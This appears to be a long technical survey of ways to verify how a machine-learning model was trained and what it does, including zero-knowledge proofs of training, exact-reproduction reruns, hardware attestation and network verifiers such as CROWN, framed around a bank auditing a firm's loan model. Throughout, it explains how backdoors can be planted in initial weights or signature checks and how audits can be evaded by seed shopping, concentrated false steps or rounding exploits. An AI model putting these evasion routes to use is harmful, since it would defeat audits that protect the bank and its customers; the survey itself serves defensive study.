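Large tables take a lot of computation, so Liao and colleagues split the input to each exponential into digits. Because e^−(1000a+b) equals e^−1000a × e^−b, two tables of 1,000 entries can replace one with a million. Their system uses five digits, with a table of 65,536 entries for each.

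The firm could prove every step separately, but a million steps would then need a million separate proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that uses recursion instead. Each proof establishes that the current step is correct and that the firm has a valid proof for the step before. This is possible because checking a proof is itself a computation, which another proof can cover. The last proof therefore establishes that the whole run is correct, and its size doesn't depend on the number of steps.

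### What the measured systems prove

Sanjam Garg and colleagues built the first practical proof of training in 2023, for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through a sigmoid. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2023 method takes roughly an hour to commit and ten minutes to prove for a model with about 1,000 weights. For simple models, it may be possible to skip proving each training step. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a proof that the weights are close to the best possible ones for the training objective.

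Kaizen covers VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights. The preprint reports that proving each training step on a batch of 16 images takes 22 minutes. At that rate, proving a modest run of 10,000 steps would take about five months.

ZKBoost is more relevant to the bank. It covers XGBoost, which financial firms often use to detect fraud. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Melissaris and colleagues designed a check that runs every example through the finished trees, adds up the statistics from the leaves to the root, and confirms that every split was the best one available. They prove that a model passes exactly when it is the one that training would have produced. Because the check already has all the trees, it can handle them in parallel instead of in the order they were trained.

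One of the datasets has about 30,000 credit-card customers, with 23 fields each and a label for whether the customer defaulted. For 100 trees, the proof took 22 minutes on a fast local network and 38 minutes on a slower one, using a single processor thread. The two parties exchanged 61 GB, and the auditor had to stay online throughout. The proof convinces only that auditor, so a regulator would have to run the protocol again.

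Liao and colleagues built a system for language models that proves one step of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's existing weights and trains small matrices added to them. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights and one training example per step, proving took two to four minutes, and making the commitments took another three to nine minutes.

zkLLMPoT, short for zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, proves that a firm's finished model achieves a stated loss on a chosen text, but not that the firm followed a training procedure. The loss measures how badly the model predicts each next word. The firm commits to its weights before the auditor chooses some public text, so it can't fit the weights to that text. It then proves that the committed weights achieve the stated loss. Liang and colleagues say that the statement being proved leaves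 out the training steps, and that this is why the computation needed doesn't grow with the length of the training run.

A backdoored model can therefore pass with a valid proof, as long as the auditor's text contains no trigger. zkLLMPoT certifies the result of a random test, which has the same limits as any other random test. Liang and colleagues compare its speed favourably with Kaizen's, but Kaizen proves a much stronger statement. They also calculated their times by adding up separate benchmarks for each kind of operation, run on synthetic numbers, rather than timing a complete proof.

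| System | What one proof covers | Model | Prover time | Proof size | Verifier time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and co-authors, 2023 | A training run | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | 10 minutes, plus an hour to commit | 350 MB | 30 s |
| Kaizen, 2024 | All steps so far, batches of 16 | VGG-11, 10 million weights | 22 minutes per step | 1.36 MB | 0.1 s |
| zkLoRA, 2025 | One fine-tuning step, batch of 1 | 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes, plus 3 to 9 to commit | 136 to 233 MB of commitments | 2 to 4 s |
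| ZKBoost, February 2026 | A training run | 100 decision trees | 19 to 53 minutes | 52 to 154 GB exchanged | Online throughout |
| zkLLMPoT, October 2026 | Loss of finished weights on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 s, plus 2 to 3 minutes to commit | 17 to 20 MiB | Under 0.5 s |

The matrix products that dominate ordinary training are among the faster parts to prove. In the zkLLMPoT benchmarks, the linear layers take 4 to 6 seconds, while softmax, the function that turns attention scores into proportions, takes more than half of the total time. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving is slow overall because the prover works with numbers up to about 256 bits wide on chips designed for 8 or 16 bits, and has to account for every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights, these values and the related data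 total about 2.9 TB, so the prover can run on one GPU only by handling the layers one at a time.

Xia and colleagues also found code that fell short of a soundness theorem. In the version of a language-model prover they tested, the proof wasn't properly tied to the weights, so verification still passed when only the weights were altered. An auditor needs to examine the proof software as well as the mathematics.

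### Exact proofs of inexact training

Most neural networks train in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The result depends on the order of addition, which can vary between chips and software versions. Two honest runs can therefore end with different weights, so there is no single correct record for a proof to match.

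Finite-field arithmetic doesn't round the way floating-point arithmetic does. The firm could prove every floating-point rounding exactly, but each one needs extra range checks, so most systems use fixed-point numbers instead, like the scaled integers above. Melissaris and colleagues show that this lowers XGBoost's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Gradients in neural networks are harder to fit into fixed-point numbers because they vary so much in size. At a resolution of 0.00001, for example, a gradient of 0.000001 rounds to zero. Xia and colleagues list it as an open question whether number formats that suit proofs keep enough accuracy for training.

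The bank must also make sure it receives the fixed-point model. If the firm delivers a floating-point model that it trained separately, the proof doesn't cover the weights the bank will use.

Two works from the past year or so propose making the proof approximate instead. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) lets the auditor accept each round if the numbers agree to within a tolerance δ. This is difficult because a wrong polynomial over the real numbers can be close to the right one at most points, which can't happen in a large finite field.

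Suppose a firm overstates a sum by 1, and the auditor picks random challenges between 0 and 1. The firm can add 2(x − ½)² to the true polynomial. This adds ½ at x = 0 and ½ at x = 1, so the total matches the false claim, but at a typical random x it adds only about ⅛. In the next round, the firm does the same with this smaller error. After 12 rounds, the error is usually less than a billionth of the original. The tolerance δ must therefore be far smaller than the initial error Δ that the auditor wants to catch. The guarantee that Bitan and colleagues prove weakens as the ratio δ/Δ grows.

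Their protocol handles a single sum. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to whole circuits of additions and multiplications, working back from the output one layer at a time. The parties compute with floating-point numbers. The auditor always accepts an honest prover whose output is within Δ₀ of the exact answer, and almost always rejects an output that is off by more than Δ. There is no guarantee for errors between Δ₀ and Δ. To control the errors, the protocol chooses all the challenges from the complex numbers at distance 1 from zero, and sets the tolerances starting at the input layer and working toward the output.

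For a circuit with 100 layers and a trillion gates, and a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly accepting, the formula puts the gap between Δ₀ and Δ at about 130,000 binary digits, ignoring an unstated constant. An honest firm would have to compute that many digits more precisely than the error it wants to rule out. This precision is sufficient but may not be necessary, so better analysis could reduce it. For now, the result shows that approximate proofs of long computations are possible in principle, but it doesn't let a firm prove an ordinary 16-bit training run.

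Small rounding differences can grow over a long training run, so the weights from an honest run may end up far from the exact answer. The firm would then have to prove separately that each step is approximately right, which would let it nudge the weights within the tolerance at every step.

### From one fine-tuning step to a large training run

No one has measured how much computation it takes to prove a large language model's full training, but the fine-tuning measurements allow a rough estimate. Xia and colleagues reran the LoRA prover on a model with 7 billion weights and one example of 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments). The run took 253 seconds on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

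- An ordinary LoRA step takes about four operations per weight per token, so this one takes 4 × 7 billion × 2,048, or about 5.7 × 10¹³. The prover therefore covered about 2.3 × 10¹¹ operations per second.
- An A100 can do at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If it reaches 40% of that in ordinary training, proving is about 550 times slower.
- Full training takes about six operations per weight per token. A model with 400 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens, about the scale of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model from 2024, needs 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.
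- Proving them at the measured rate would take 1.6 × 10¹⁴ GPU-seconds, or about 5 million GPU-years. At one dollar per GPU-hour, that is about $44 billion, compared with $80 million for the training.

The slowdown of 550 is uncertain. Xia and colleagues report 11,100 for the same measurement, which implies that an ordinary step takes 0.023 seconds. But even at peak speed, an A100 would need 0.18 seconds for a full step, so their baseline seems to cover only part of a step. 550 is the better figure if the proof covers a full step, but 11,100 is right if the proof covers only the same part as the baseline.

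Proofs of inference give a more optimistic figure. Xia and colleagues cite the company Attestable, which reports proving 53 tokens per second on one newer H100 GPU for a model with 31 billion weights. That is a slowdown of about 120 times, calculated by the same method. Applying this figure to training assumes that the backward pass is no harder to prove than the forward pass and that training works in a similar number format. Neither has been shown at this scale.

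| Basis | Slowdown | Time on 100,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training without a proof | 1 | 33 days |
| Attestable's inference rate, applied to training | 120 | 11 years |
| LoRA proof, if it covers a full step | 550 | 50 years |
| LoRA proof, slowdown as Xia and colleagues report it | 11,100 | 1,000 years |

These figures exclude recursion, which nobody has measured on a model this large. They also leave out repeated commitments to the weights. In full training the weights change at every step, so the firm must commit to them again each time. At the rate Liang and colleagues measured, about 130 seconds per billion weights, this takes around 14 GPU-hours per step. That is still less than 0.1% of the total if each step processes 15 million tokens, because proving the intermediate values takes so much more computation.

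Larger batches should help a little. In the LoRA measurements, opening the commitments to the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the example had 64 tokens or 2,048, so longer inputs spread that time over more tokens. Better hardware should help too, though speeding up one part of a prover often moves the bottleneck to another. Xia and colleagues cite a GPU system that made sum-checks eight times faster but complete proofs only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. Their own four engineering changes to a language-model prover reduced its total time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

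Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more hopeful in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. By November, Xia and colleagues were citing the paper as *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*. According to Xia and colleagues' summary, it proposes that developers commit to the computation while it runs, using equipment that observes the traffic between machines. Recording that traffic at full speed is still an open problem.

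Committing to a training step takes much less computation than proving it, so Xia and colleagues suggest that a firm could commit to every step and prove only a random sample. If the firm proved one step in 1,000, the 50 years in the table would fall to 18 days. Sampling works well against widespread shortcuts. If a firm falsified 1% of the steps in a run of a million, a sample of 1,000 would miss all of them with a probability of about 1 in 23,000. But a firm that falsified a single step would go undetected 99.9% of the time, and the backdoors hidden in random initial weights require no false steps.

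## What a proof of training does not establish

Suppose the firm pays for a complete proof of training and the auditor accepts it. The bank then knows that the committed weights result from running the stated procedure on the committed data with some set of random numbers. But the firm may have chosen the random numbers, the data or the procedure to its own advantage, and even honest choices can produce a harmful model.

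### Drawing the random numbers together

A firm can hide a backdoor in a network's initial weights and then follow the training procedure exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the auditor supplies the random numbers, the firm proves that it drew them properly, or several servers generate them jointly.

In each case, the agreed procedure should use a public generator to expand a short random string, called a seed, into all the random numbers that training needs. The firm then can't shape the weights around a secret key. For a cosine key chosen in advance, an honest feature lands within 0.01 of a half-integer about 2% of the time, so the probability that 100 features all do so is about 10⁻¹⁷⁰. The firm can still look for a key after seeing the weights, but so can anyone else. This argument assumes that nobody can find a seed with a special output faster than by trial and error.

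A firm that picks the seed can still influence which applicants its model approves, because honest runs with different seeds disagree about borderline applicants. If one run in 1,000 approves a favoured applicant, the firm can retrain until it gets such a run, and then prove that run. At 30 seconds per run, 1,000 attempts take about eight hours. Tan and colleagues prove that the weights are close to the optimum instead of proving the training steps, and they describe this freedom to pick the seed as a more urgent reason for doing so than efficiency. Their method works only for convex problems such as logistic regression, where training has a single best result. Neural networks can settle into many different solutions depending on the seed.

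If the bank supplies the seed, it doesn't need to trust the firm on this point. A regulator who relies on the same audit has to trust the bank, which could have gone shopping for a seed itself. A joint coin flip solves this problem. With four-bit numbers, it works as follows:

1. The firm draws 0110 and sends the bank a commitment to it.
2. The bank draws 1011 and sends it openly.
3. The firm opens its commitment. Both parties compare the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, and get the seed 1101.

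If either party draws its number at random, all 16 seeds are equally likely. Without the commitment, the firm could wait for the bank's 1011 and reply with the number that gives the seed it wants. With more than two parties, everyone commits before anyone reveals a number, and the seed is random as long as one of them is honest. Real seeds have perhaps 256 bits, and the exchange still takes a fraction of a second.

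The procedure is vulnerable because the firm learns the seed before the bank does and can refuse to open its commitment. If the firm can blame a crash and restart up to 19 times, an outcome that 5% of seeds produce has a 64% chance of coming up at least once. The bank should therefore set a deadline for opening the commitment that is too short for a training run, treat a refusal as a failed audit, and keep a record of every seed it agrees to.

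To prove that it drew the seed properly, the firm has to derive the seed from something outside its control. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, compute the seed by hashing the whole dataset together with a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. The seed fixes both the initial weights and the order of the examples, and changing one bit of the data changes both completely. This blocks earlier attacks in which a trainer who knew the current weights designed or reordered examples to push the weights in a chosen direction. It doesn't stop a trainer from trying many seeds and keeping the one it prefers, because the 32-bit number alone allows about four billion seeds, and reordering the dataset before hashing gives more.

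*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) requires a public seed that nobody could predict, so a model prepared beforehand fails the check. The auditor then has to trust whoever publishes the seed. Whichever remedy the bank uses, the firm must commit to its data and settings before the seed is known, or it could tailor them to the seed.

### What a commitment says about the data

A commitment stops the firm from swapping its dataset later, but the dataset may have been bad from the start. The proof would still be valid if the firm had added 200 invented customers who share an employer and always repay, or left out some of the defaults. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data. It pairs provenance records of the datasets the trainer was allowed to use with proofs of training that establish which batches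 it did use.

*ZKPROV* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof that a model was trained on an authenticated dataset. The proof does not cover how the training was done, so an auditor worried about backdoors would also need a proof of the computation. Authentication also does not establish that the data is accurate. Allen and colleagues give the example of a weather report, where software can confirm that the report came from a particular website but not that it is raining. Similarly, a signature on a repayment record can show which lender issued it, but the bank still has to trust that lender. A cautious bank could insist that the firm train only on the bank's own records, but it would lose the benefit of any other data the firm has.

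The firm might also train on data it doesn't declare. A full cryptographic proof rules this out, but it takes too much computation for large models. Choi and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that takes less computation, which they call a proof of training data. The trainer hands over its data, its code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

Choi and colleagues' main test relies on language models briefly memorising the text they have just been trained on. The auditor measures how much better the model predicts each training text than text held out of training. The researchers trained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model on 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, this advantage was largest at the checkpoint right after the model had trained on the text, then faded. Checking 1% of the texts takes about 1.3% of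 the computation used for training. The test exposes invented checkpoints and can flag segments where the trainer skipped some of the declared data.

Testing a model on particular texts can't expose extra training data, because the auditor doesn't know which texts to test. Retraining a segment of the run reveals even small additions, but only if the auditor picks the right segment. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5% of computer code, the weights moved noticeably further than usual, which would tell the auditor where to look. A firm that adds a modest amount to a few segments would escape detection. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors, and it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist before training starts. It also requires the firm to trust the auditor with its data and weights.

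*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside the training and records every step instead. It writes a signed log containing a hash of each batch and a fingerprint of the weights before and after each step. Each entry depends on the one before, so the trainer can't replace one later without detection. The program also reruns a random 1% of the steps. An auditor can use the log to check whether a particular text was in the training data. In tests that spread undeclared data evenly over a run, the system almost always detected the amounts that earlier research had found to be harmful.

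Like sampled proofs, the log is weak against an attack concentrated in a few steps. If a verifier reruns a random 1% of steps, a single false step has a 99% chance of escaping detection, and the chance of catching at least one reaches 99% only when 459 steps are false. This calculation does not establish whether one false step could plant a lasting backdoor.

The logging program runs on the trainer's machines, so the auditor has to trust that the trainer can't alter it or copy its signing key. Liu and Sharma protect the program with a practical form of obfuscation, which has to keep the auditor's secrets from the trainer. They describe the obfuscation's security as an engineering assumption. Obfuscation can also help a dishonest trainer hide a backdoor from the auditor.

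### When the firm also designs the procedure

If the bank hires the firm for its expertise, the firm itself writes the training procedure it later proves it followed. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this a more serious problem than the amount of computation the proofs require, and they leave it to future work.

Suppose designing the loan model involves 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to cap very high incomes or drop incomplete applications. These allow about a million procedures, many of them defensible. A dishonest firm can search for one whose model favours its client and present the choice as expert judgement. Making the decisions by coin flip would not solve this, because the bank is paying the firm to choose well.

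The bank could include the search in the procedure. The firm would commit in advance to a list of candidates and a rule for choosing among them, such as the highest accuracy on records the bank has withheld, and then prove every training run. At the 22 minutes ZKBoost needed on credit-card data, proving 100 candidates would take about 37 hours. For a large neural network, proving even one run is already impractical, and this would multiply the work. Alternatively, the bank could pay a second expert to review the procedure, but it would then have to trust that expert.

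Existing systems don't attempt to verify how a scientist chose which run to submit. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) let a scientist experiment privately and then post a "blueprint" for each run that needs checking. A public ledger keeps every posted blueprint and its verdict, including failures, but doesn't record the private experiments. They state that the system doesn't verify how the scientist arrived at a blueprint.

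Secrecy can widen this gap. In Peigné and colleagues' proposed design, a general-purpose checking program reads the training specification privately, and the auditor sees only the specification's hash. This protects the developer's trade secrets and suits the design's immediate aim of enforcing limits on developers' computation. But an auditor looking for backdoors would learn only that the developer followed a specification the auditor has never read, which could include a layer that checks signatures.

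### Faults that nobody planted

Even if the seed is random, the data is genuine and the procedure is sensible, a fraudster may be able to fool the model without a planted trigger, because honestly trained classifiers also have adversarial examples. The model may also have learned the prejudices of the loan officers whose past decisions it was trained on. A valid proof would help the bank show that the firm did what it was asked, but it would not make the model safer to use.

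A few training procedures guarantee a property of the resulting network, so a proof that the firm followed the procedure also proves the property. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes proofs that a firm trained with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each example at every step and adds random noise. Roughly, differential privacy at level ε means that changing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, someone who tampers with three examples can raise the chance that the model approves a particular application from 1% to at most about 20%. The noise lowers accuracy. The guarantee also fails if the firm can choose the noise, so this remedy needs a trustworthy seed too. For most other properties, the auditor has to examine the finished network.

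### Rerunning part of the training

If a cryptographic proof requires too much computation, the auditor can rerun some of the training and compare the results. In the scheme of Nguyen and colleagues, the trainer commits to its checkpoints during training. An unpredictable random draw then selects k short segments, and the auditor reruns each one from its starting checkpoint. If the trainer skipped a fraction s of the segments, it passes with probability at most (1 − s)ᵏ. If it skipped 10% of them, checking 10 segments misses the fraud up to 35% of the time, and checking 29 brings that below 5%.

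The draws must stay secret until the trainer has committed to the whole run. If the auditor announces them epoch by epoch, the trainer knows when the last draw has passed and can fake everything after it. The auditor should also check that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last segment ends at the delivered model. Otherwise, a trainer could submit genuine segments from one run and the weights from another. Nguyen and colleagues haven't implemented this check, though it only requires comparing hashes.

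Researchers have shown that early non-cryptographic proofs of learning could be forged. One reason is that GPUs don't reproduce training exactly, so the auditor has to tolerate some discrepancy, and a forger can keep a fake proof within that tolerance. For the image classifiers in the SciCheck experiments, the tolerance ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance that the weights moved during a segment. In one case, a segment passed even though the trainer had computed only 35 of its 50 steps.

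### Getting two machines to agree exactly

The auditor wouldn't need a tolerance if honest reruns matched bit for bit. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieve this by computing with extra digits and rounding after each operation. Rounding removes most differences between machines, but two results can still fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If one GPU computes 0.12499 and another computes 0.12501, rounding to two decimals gives 0.12 and 0.13. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor copies those decisions. With this method, three types of GPU produced identical weights for an image classifier and a 117-million-weight language model. The log for the language model takes about 20 MB per step, although the auditor needs only around 20 of its entries.

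An auditor can now rerun the whole training run and compare a single hash. If the hashes differ, the two sides compare checkpoints at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of the half where they diverged, and so on. For a million steps, about 20 comparisons identify the first disputed step, and a judge needs to rerun only that step. The client needs at least one honest auditor, and the trainer has to trust the auditors with its model.

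The rounding log could let a trainer who knows the auditor's type of GPU choose among slightly different results, about a million (2²⁰) for a step with 20 close cases. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this freedom isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, because every version still uses the right data and settings, and the versions differ less than models trained on the same data in a different order. They leave a full analysis to future work.

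*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the log by making every GPU add numbers in the same order. The client gives the same job to two or more trainers. If their results differ, a referee narrows the dispute to one training step and then to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and recomputes only that. The client gets the correct model if at least one trainer is honest. If all the trainers collude, or all use the same compromised data centre, they may return the same wrong model, and the referee would have no dispute to check. The method currently works only when each trainer uses a single GPU and 32-bit arithmetic.

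| Evidence | Largest model tested | Extra computing | Chance of catching one tampered step | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot checks (Nguyen and colleagues) | 500,000 weights | 1.5 to 2.3 retrainings, mostly for a reference run | 1.5% to 12% | The source of the random draws |
| Signed log with 1% of steps rerun (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more training time | 1% | The logging program on the trainer's machines |
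| Full rerun with a rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million weights | 20% to 40% more for the trainer, plus a slower full rerun | Near certain if the weights change | At least one auditor |
| Competing trainers (Arun and colleagues) | 1 billion weights for full training | At least one extra run, each 67% slower on an A100 | Near certain if the weights change | At least one trainer |

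The slowdown from exact reproduction has since shrunk in some settings. Peigné and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 GPUs. But one common way of splitting a large model across GPUs still loses 64% to 89% of its communication speed when made reproducible.

They also point out that commitments supplied entirely by the trainer could describe a consistent computation that never took place. As a remedy, they propose that the auditor install a device to record traffic between the trainer's machines. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes similar network taps and rerunning randomly chosen pieces of the record in a facility cut off from outside networks. The developer and the auditor would both have to trust the taps and that facility.

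### Signatures from hardware

The auditor can avoid rerunning anything if the trainer runs the computation in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The TEE can sign a statement of which program ran, using a key that only the chip holds, and the auditor checks the signature, a process called attestation.

The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody can extract a key. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU. Peigné and colleagues object that only a few companies make suitable chips, which is a problem for an agreement between countries that don't trust one another's suppliers. They estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and deploy.

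Older GPUs have no TEE of their own, so *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) pairs them with a separate one, which keeps a trusted copy of the training state while the GPU does most of the computation. The TEE recomputes a random selection of steps and stops the training if a discrepancy exceeds a set tolerance. It also adds up smaller discrepancies, so a trainer can't keep changing the weights by amounts that are each within the tolerance. At the end, the TEE releases the model with a certificate, so the trainer can't substitute another model at that point. The certificate covers only the steps that the TEE recomputed.

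## Proving properties of the finished network

Proofs of training show how a firm made its model. The bank also wants to know what the model will do. An auditor who has the weights can sometimes prove this, whatever happened during training.

Suppose the auditor asks whether any application in a stated range gets a decision it shouldn't. Each neuron in a ReLU network is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. Once the auditor fixes which neurons are on, the network reduces to a weighted sum, and standard methods can quickly determine whether a bad application exists in that case. But n neurons have 2ⁿ on-off combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks with 300 ReLUs, which have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

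They also proved that the problem is NP-complete. A bad application is quick to check once someone finds it, but a fast method for finding one in every network would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The rule "a or b or not c" becomes 1 − ReLU(c − a − b), which equals 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it fails. The network adds up one such term per rule, plus a few ReLUs that raise the score when inputs are exactly 0 or 1. The score can reach the maximum only if some input satisfies every rule, so deciding whether it can reach the maximum means solving the puzzle.

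This result concerns the worst case, and solvers handle many large practical puzzles quickly. Katz and colleagues found that their program could ignore many of the ReLUs. They used it on prototype networks for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

A dishonest firm also can't rely on NP-completeness alone to hide a trigger, because that requires a problem that is hard on average and a secret key. Digital signatures and lattice problems provide both. If a network contains a signature check, an efficient verifier searching for a bad input will almost certainly run out of time. It then returns "unknown", which isn't false but leaves open whether a bad input exists.

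### Bounds for two neurons

Most verifiers try to avoid the 2ⁿ cases by computing bounds. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where x can be anything from −1 to 1, and approves those with a positive score. At most one of the two neurons is on at a time, so the lowest possible score is 0.5 and the bank approves every application in this range. A verifier can prove that the score is always positive in several ways.

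- **Intervals.** Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This is true but doesn't prove approval, because it allows for both neurons reaching 1 together.
- **Linear bounds.** On this range, ReLU(x) is at most ½ + ½x, and ReLU(−x) is at most ½ − ½x. The sum of these two bounds is 1 for every x, so the score is at least 0.5.
- **Splitting.** If x is negative, the first neuron is off, and if x is positive, the second is off. Intervals then give a lower bound of 0.5 in each half.

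The CROWN algorithm computes linear bounds for whole networks in polynomial time. It works through the layers in order and traces each layer's bounds back to the input, replacing every activation on the way with a straight line above or below it, depending on the sign of the weight. In deep networks these lines can be too loose to prove a true property, so the strongest tools also adjust the lines and split the problem into cases where necessary.

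*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual contest between verification tools, which compared 13 of them on 3,618 timed questions about 553 networks. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting.

| Network | Weights | Input numbers | Property to prove or refute |
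|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Correct advice throughout a region |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Same label if each colour value moves by at most 1/255 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Same label after small changes to an image |
| Image generator with a distance estimator | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | Picture shows a vehicle at about the requested distance |
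| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same label after changes to one, several or all pixels |

The number of weights is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. A network with five inputs has a much smaller input space to search than an image classifier, and some of the VGG-16 verification questions allow only a single pixel to change.

Training also makes a large difference. The team that supplied the CIFAR-100 networks used CROWN's bounds during training, which pushes the network towards weights for which the bounds are tight. The team trained one of the transformers with an added penalty based on interval bounds, and cut the transformers down to two or three layers. These transformers label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

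Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after every operation, so a correct proof may not hold for it. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that exploited this difference, and a leading exact verifier missed them. An auditor therefore needs a verifier that accounts for rounding. PyRAT, one of this year's entrants, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

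### Certificates and the impossibility theorems

A certificate with a limit of 1/255 covers every change to the lowest bits of an image, including a signature written into them. If a sound verifier issues this certificate for an image, no such signature can change the image's label. This doesn't contradict the theorem about signature backdoors, because that theorem applies to auditors who only submit queries, while the verifier reads the weights.

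By the certifier inequality, such checks help against hidden backdoors only to the extent that honestly trained networks pass them. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) ran CROWN on 100 inputs for each of several networks. It certified 54 for a classifier of medical queries, 18 for a network that chooses actions for a lunar lander, and 3 for a network that detects text written by robots. For simple handwritten-digit classifiers, it certified 93 to 100. CROWN alone doesn't split the problem into cases, so a stronger tool might certify more.

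A certificate also covers only the stated kind of change. A certificate for changes of up to 1/255 per colour value doesn't cover a sticker that completely changes twenty pixels. No certificate that the output stays the same can reveal the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, because it makes a network ignore a large change that should affect its output.

Certificates for 10,000 test images also don't cover the next image, but the bank can run the verifier on each application as it arrives. An application containing a trigger is close to one that gets the opposite decision, so no sound verifier can certify it for changes of that size. The bank could then send every uncertified application to a human. This is an inference from what certificates mean, not a published defence, and its usefulness depends on how many ordinary applications the verifier can certify. CROWN takes about half a second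 per input on the largest digit classifiers that Zhong and colleagues tested, which have 2.9 million weights. As with smoothing, the bank has to know how large a trigger can be.

For a network with only a few input fields, the bank could ask for a guarantee that covers all applications at once. The competition's new specification language can express properties of two copies of the same network, so an auditor could ask whether any two applications that differ only in the last digits of the amount get very different scores. The property has to be about scores rather than decisions, because any cut-off separates some pair of nearly identical applications.

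### Certificates that keep the weights secret

A firm that won't reveal its weights can run the verifier itself and prove in zero knowledge that it did so correctly. In PANDA, a system by Zhong and colleagues, the firm first runs the CROWN verifier as usual. It then commits to the weights and every intermediate bound, and proves that each step follows from the one before, using sum-checks for the matrix products and tables for most of the rest.

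The difficult part is proving that a line stays above an activation curve throughout a range, since the range contains infinitely many points. For S-shaped curves such as tanh, the gap between line and curve can be smallest only at an end of the range or where the two have equal slopes. The slopes are equal at no more than two points, so checking those points and the two ends is enough.

The firm must also hide whether those places lie inside the range, because revealing this would leak information about the weights. For example, a line can be drawn through the end points of tanh on the range from −1.5 to 0.2. The line and the curve have the same slope again at about 0.68, where the line is 0.08 below the curve. This doesn't matter, because 0.68 is outside the range. The firm proves only that the product of two numbers isn't negative. The first number is the end of the range minus that point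 (0.2 − 0.68), and the second is the line's height minus the curve's at that point (−0.08). Both are negative here, so their product is positive. If the point were inside the range and the line were above the curve, both numbers would be positive and so would their product, so the auditor can't tell whether the point is inside the range.

For a four-layer ReLU digit classifier with 2.9 million weights, proving one certificate takes 226 seconds on a single processor core, about 500 times as long as running CROWN. At that rate, certificates for 1,000 inputs would take about 63 hours. Each proof is 17 MB and takes about 10 seconds to check. With tanh in place of ReLU, proving one certificate takes 334 seconds.

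An earlier system, FairProof, goes through the combinations of active neurons one by one. It works on a network with ten hidden neurons, but Zhong and colleagues could not get it to finish on a digit classifier with two layers of about 20 neurons. They tried five inputs; four runs were still going after an hour, and the fifth ran out of memory.

PANDA's proof covers CROWN run on rounded integers, and Zhong and colleagues haven't shown that the rounded bounds are always valid. In their tests, PANDA and ordinary CROWN agreed on every property that CROWN certified, but a dishonest firm could look for a network on which they disagree. Azkaban, another system from 2026, fixes this by tracking the rounding errors with intervals. According to Zhong and colleagues, it takes longer than PANDA to produce proofs, and its proofs are much larger. The PANDA code they tested leaves out the steps that keep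 the weights secret, and they expect that adding those steps would increase proving time by a small constant factor.

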